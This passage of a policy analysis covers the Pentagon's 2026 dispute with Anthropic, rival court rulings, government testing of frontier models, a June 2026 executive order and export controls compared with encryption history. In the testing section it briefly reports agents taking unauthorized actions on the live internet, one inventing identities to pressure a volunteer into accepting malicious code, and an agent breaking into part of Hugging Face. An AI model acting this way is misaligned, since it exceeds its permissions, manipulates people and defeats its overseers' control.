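The Pentagon excluded Anthropic rather than carry out its other threat, a DPA order, so no court ruled on whether such an order would be legal. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, had analyzed that question the day after the February meeting. He thought the answer depended on whether the government demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions or demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restraints it learned in training.

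The DPA's most familiar power, which agencies use routinely, lets the government require a company to fill defense orders before others. Under broader provisions, the president can require companies to accept contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about how far it goes.

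On the first demand, the government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, which the language about conditions seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein considered the question open but thought the statute's breadth somewhat favored the government.

An order to retrain a model is harder to defend. The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not clearly say that a company must make a product it does not already make, and by default the regulations let companies reject orders for items they do not supply. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of officials who find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. But the government can argue from the text of the DPA, which defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

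Facts from the later lawsuit would help both sides. According to evidence that the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a replacement. That makes a retrained Claude look like a new product. But Anthropic already makes separate models for national security customers, so the government could present another variant as a normal part of the company's business.

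Rozenshtein considered Apple's case the closest precedent but thought the government would have a stronger case under the DPA. The All Writs Act fills gaps in powers that courts already have, whereas Congress wrote the DPA to compel production. The DPA also leaves much of the judgment about necessity to the president, so a company would have a weaker argument that its help was unnecessary than Apple had once a vendor could unlock the San Bernardino phone. Even so, a judge might hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. When Hegseth made the threat, the DPA's latest extension ran only through September 2026, so a later order would depend on a renewal.

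A threat can work even if none of this reaches a judge. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. That made it harder for Anthropic to refuse, but it also weakened any argument that the Pentagon needed Claude in particular.

### Is a model's training a form of speech?

An AI company could make a stronger version of Apple's free-speech argument. Apple would have written a small tool to switch off security features, but Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and express certain values. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*. In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. On this view, the government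 could not force Anthropic to create new Claude models willing to take part in mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

The compelled-speech argument depends on whether the Pentagon needed new models. The Northern District of California described the usage limits on military work as "purely contractual", with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them. If so, the company could have complied by deleting two clauses, which is much harder to call compelled speech. The argument is stronger if the model refuses tasks and the government orders its developer to train the refusals out. Even then, as Rozenshtein noted, the law is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic decisions about what to show people as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

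### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two designations rested on different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim on August 27, 2026. The law in that case, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as covering covert attacks and found that openly insisting on contract terms was not a covert attack.

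The government's account of the danger had also changed. In his original memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, a fear similar to the one Nvidia's critics had about remote off-switches in chips. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model before use and decides when to install it, and that many software suppliers could in theory do the same.

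Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the risk. Yet the day after Hegseth finalized the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

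A month later, on September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied section 4713 of Title 41, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

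Lin had given much less weight to the same kind of evidence. The refusals described in that case came from the public version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using instead of a government model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

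The different statutes explain only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin also had to consider the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But the D.C. Circuit judges and Lin also plainly disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

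Both cases were about the government's refusal to buy, so neither required a decision on whether it can force a developer to alter a model. Lin mentioned the DPA threat only as a sign that officials did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. In describing Claude's limits, Lin focused on contract clauses, while the majority in Washington focused on behavior built into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Anthropic uses both kinds of limit, but a future DPA case could depend on which kind the government wants removed.

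The exclusion from Pentagon contracts therefore stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had told the lawyers in May, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive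 branch in three major cases since 2018.

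## Government testing of AI models and limits on who may have them

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits. A government that only wants to test what a model can do needs less than that, and the risk from its testing depends on how the testers access the model.

### What testers need and what thieves could take

The word "access" is vague. It could mean that officials use a service the company runs or install the model on their own systems, as Defense One pointed out in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). It could also mean that testers study the model on the developer's premises.

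| Form of access | What a tester can learn | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | How the model responds to chosen requests | Login details, which the developer can cancel, and records of the tests |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | What happens inside the model, and how easily further training removes its safeguards | The testers' notes, or more if a visitor helps an intruder |
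| A transferred copy of the weights | Anything the testers have the time and computers to investigate | The model itself |

Querying a model is the easiest form of access to arrange, but it can understate the model's abilities, because safeguards make the model refuse dangerous requests. Testers may therefore want a version with looser safeguards. Queries also reveal little about why a model behaves as it does. Inspectors on the premises can examine its internal calculations and retrain it while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

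If an intelligence agency sends secret test questions to a company's servers, the company may see them. The agency can avoid this if the company gives it a copy of the model to run itself. This arrangement best protects the government's secrets, but it puts the company's secrets at the most risk.

Testing also poses a danger that key escrow did not, because a model can act during a test. A government that tests such models therefore has to contain them as well as guard them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). One agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer rejected it. In July an OpenAI agent broke into part of Hugging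 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had loosened the safeguards.

### How far the case against escrow applies

Abelson and colleagues worried about powerful secrets being kept ready for use, about covert access, and about how many agencies would share that access and how many products it would involve. Testing AI models involves few products, since only a handful of companies make the most capable models. It also need not be covert. The developer knows about the test, and outside experts could check a testing facility's defenses by trying to break in.

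The other two worries depend on the form of access. A leaked tester's login is a fairly small risk, because the developer can cancel it, limit the number of queries and watch for misuse. Inspection doesn't move the weights, but each visitor with deep access is another person a spy could bribe.

The theft of a transferred copy of a model's weights would in some ways be worse than the theft of an escrow key, which is useless without the encrypted messages. The thief would need only computers to run the model, and could train its safeguards away. Each additional government that demands a copy creates another place to steal it from.

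Key escrow creates a secret that would not otherwise exist, whereas an AI developer already keeps its model's weights on the servers that run its service. Giving the government a copy for testing adds a risk that depends on how well the government guards it. The testing agency could also delete its copy after the test, while an escrow agent has to keep old keys.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

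American testing began with voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 with a Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment model evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

President Trump's order of June 2 gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump withdrew it amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI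 Developers* (2026).

The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework, due by August 1, under which a developer could

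- ask whether a model it was developing qualified;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Access had to come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, precautions against insider threats, and limits on use and disclosure. The order did not specify whether the government would query a model or receive its weights, leaving that question, the most important one for security, to the framework. It also barred interpreting its testing provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

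### What the government issued

The White House says it finalized the framework on August 1. It described the terms to leading developers at a meeting three days later but did not publish them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that open-weight models, which anyone may download, were exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, said the framework covered only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, a phrase that companies and officials might interpret differently.

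Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the documents on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

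Protect Democracy went further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), arguing that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. Under the text of the order, however, a developer may decline to take part and still release its model, so on that reading the framework is not an AI access mandate. But outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished terms match the order.

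Companies may also feel pressure to join. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA applies the label using a test that the developer can neither see nor contest. The order sets no penalty for refusing access, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. Developers might reasonably take that warning seriously after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

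The NSA judges how dangerous a model is, but it may also want the model for the same abilities that make it dangerous. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones.

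Nobody outside the government has a formal role in checking the NSA's judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory make independent assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The public may also have less evidence to go on, since Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* of June 26, 2026 cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But Blaze was an outsider when he found the Clipper Chip's flaw, and outsiders would have no chance to find flaws in a fully classified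 test.

The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can restrict a dangerous hosted model the same day but cannot restrict one whose weights it has released, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. The administration wants American open models to become the world's preferred choice, and a delay could help Chinese competitors, but these are commercial reasons rather than security ones. Xinhua reported that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

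### Amodei asks for testing by law

Ten years after Apple fought a court order to help unlock one phone, the head of a leading AI company asked Congress to require outside testing for his own industry.

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the proposal developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger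 model to help build the next one.

The contrast with Apple is less sharp than it looks, because Apple was protecting its customers' data, while a model test can leave customers' conversations alone and expose mainly the developer's own secrets. Evaluators can also do much of their work inside the laboratory, without taking the weights away. Anthropic could support such testing and still refuse the Pentagon, because letting officials examine a product does not mean letting them use it for any purpose.

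The commercial effects also differ. An order to Apple would have weakened a selling point of the iPhone, whereas a testing law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic could be careful without losing ground to less careful rivals. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

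Sacks's objection has some merit against the testing requirements, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. A law could reduce this problem by covering only the most capable models. The objection applies less well to the waiting period, which would first delay whichever company was ahead.

### Export controls on encryption

Testing informs a government about a model but does not stop anyone from using it. To limit who can use a model, governments have turned to export controls, which the United States tried on encryption decades ago. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, traces the history of those controls.

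Before the 1970s, almost nobody outside government needed encryption. Then businesses began sending sensitive data over computer networks, and publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography. The NSA tried to stop the funding and warned the organizers of a conference that the event would break arms export rules. After a public outcry and congressional hearings, the agency began talks with universities in 1979. They agreed that some research deserved a security review and that the review should have limits.

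For most of the next two decades the United States classified encryption products as munitions. A company needed to pass a national security review before selling one abroad, and strong encryption generally failed unless the product included key escrow. As banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on secure connections, American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors that had no such restrictions. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits weakened the controls, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

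Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who most worried the security agencies could still get it. The controls also led technical standards to include a weak "export-grade" option, which was still causing security problems long after the controls ended. In 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio standard used by emergency services around the world.

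### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing of new models, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. A rule based on nationality is difficult for an online service to apply, because the service may know where a customer is but not the nationalities of the customer's employees.

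The order was meant to keep foreigners from using Mythos 5, but parts of the NSA also lost access during the dispute, Defense One reported. The department withdrew the order on June 30, with conditions.

The episode shows how much power a government has over a hosted model. Customers use the model through the developer's servers, so they lose access when those servers stop responding. Encryption controls never gave governments this power, because a program already sold abroad kept running on the buyer's computer. A mistaken order against a hosted model can interrupt every customer's work at once.

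Released weights, like the exported program, are hard to recall. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the developer and can pass copies to others. The developer can take down the original file or change the license, but neither step deletes copies people already have. The developer also can't force users to install a safer version. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, so a control on a hosted service works only as long as the developer keeps its weights secure.

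### Will controls on AI fail in the same way?

Skeptics expect limits on AI models to fail as the encryption controls did, inconveniencing honest customers while determined users get around them. Others argue that governments have much more power over AI because it depends on large companies and scarce equipment. Each side is right about a different stage of a model's development and use.

Governments can control the training of leading AI models more easily than the development of encryption. A small team can write good encryption software on ordinary computers, but training a leading AI model takes a huge investment and a large number of advanced chips. Few companies can train one, and a government can find them all. Export limits on chips, perhaps with location checks, can also slow developers in other countries, though smuggling makes these limits less effective.

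The skeptics' case is stronger for model weights because they are a file, and stealing or sharing them costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Anyone with a copy still needs chips, since a large model takes expensive hardware to run and serving millions of users takes data centers. A government could therefore hinder widespread commercial use of a leaked model more easily than its use by a few well-equipped hackers, who may be the greater worry.

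Open-weight models are the skeptics' best evidence. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, have released increasingly capable models at low cost, Nextgov noted. A foreign customer cut off from Claude can switch to one of them, much as buyers in the 1990s turned to foreign encryption products. The substitute may be worse, which can matter a great deal for the hardest tasks, including finding unknown software flaws. But if an open model catches up within months, the restriction delays access to that capability by only that long. The delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their systems.

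Vermeer reached a similar conclusion before any of these models existed. Controls on physical things tend to work better than controls on information. International oversight like that for nuclear technology might therefore suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. Vermeer advised caution about copying the encryption controls, which worked best while the NSA had the agreement of researchers and businesses and broke down as that agreement disappeared.

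Vermeer instead used genetic engineering as the precedent for AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily halted some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and they kept to the halt. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist defied later rules and announced the first gene-edited babies. Limits on open-weight AI are even more vulnerable to a single defector, because one release can supply everyone else.
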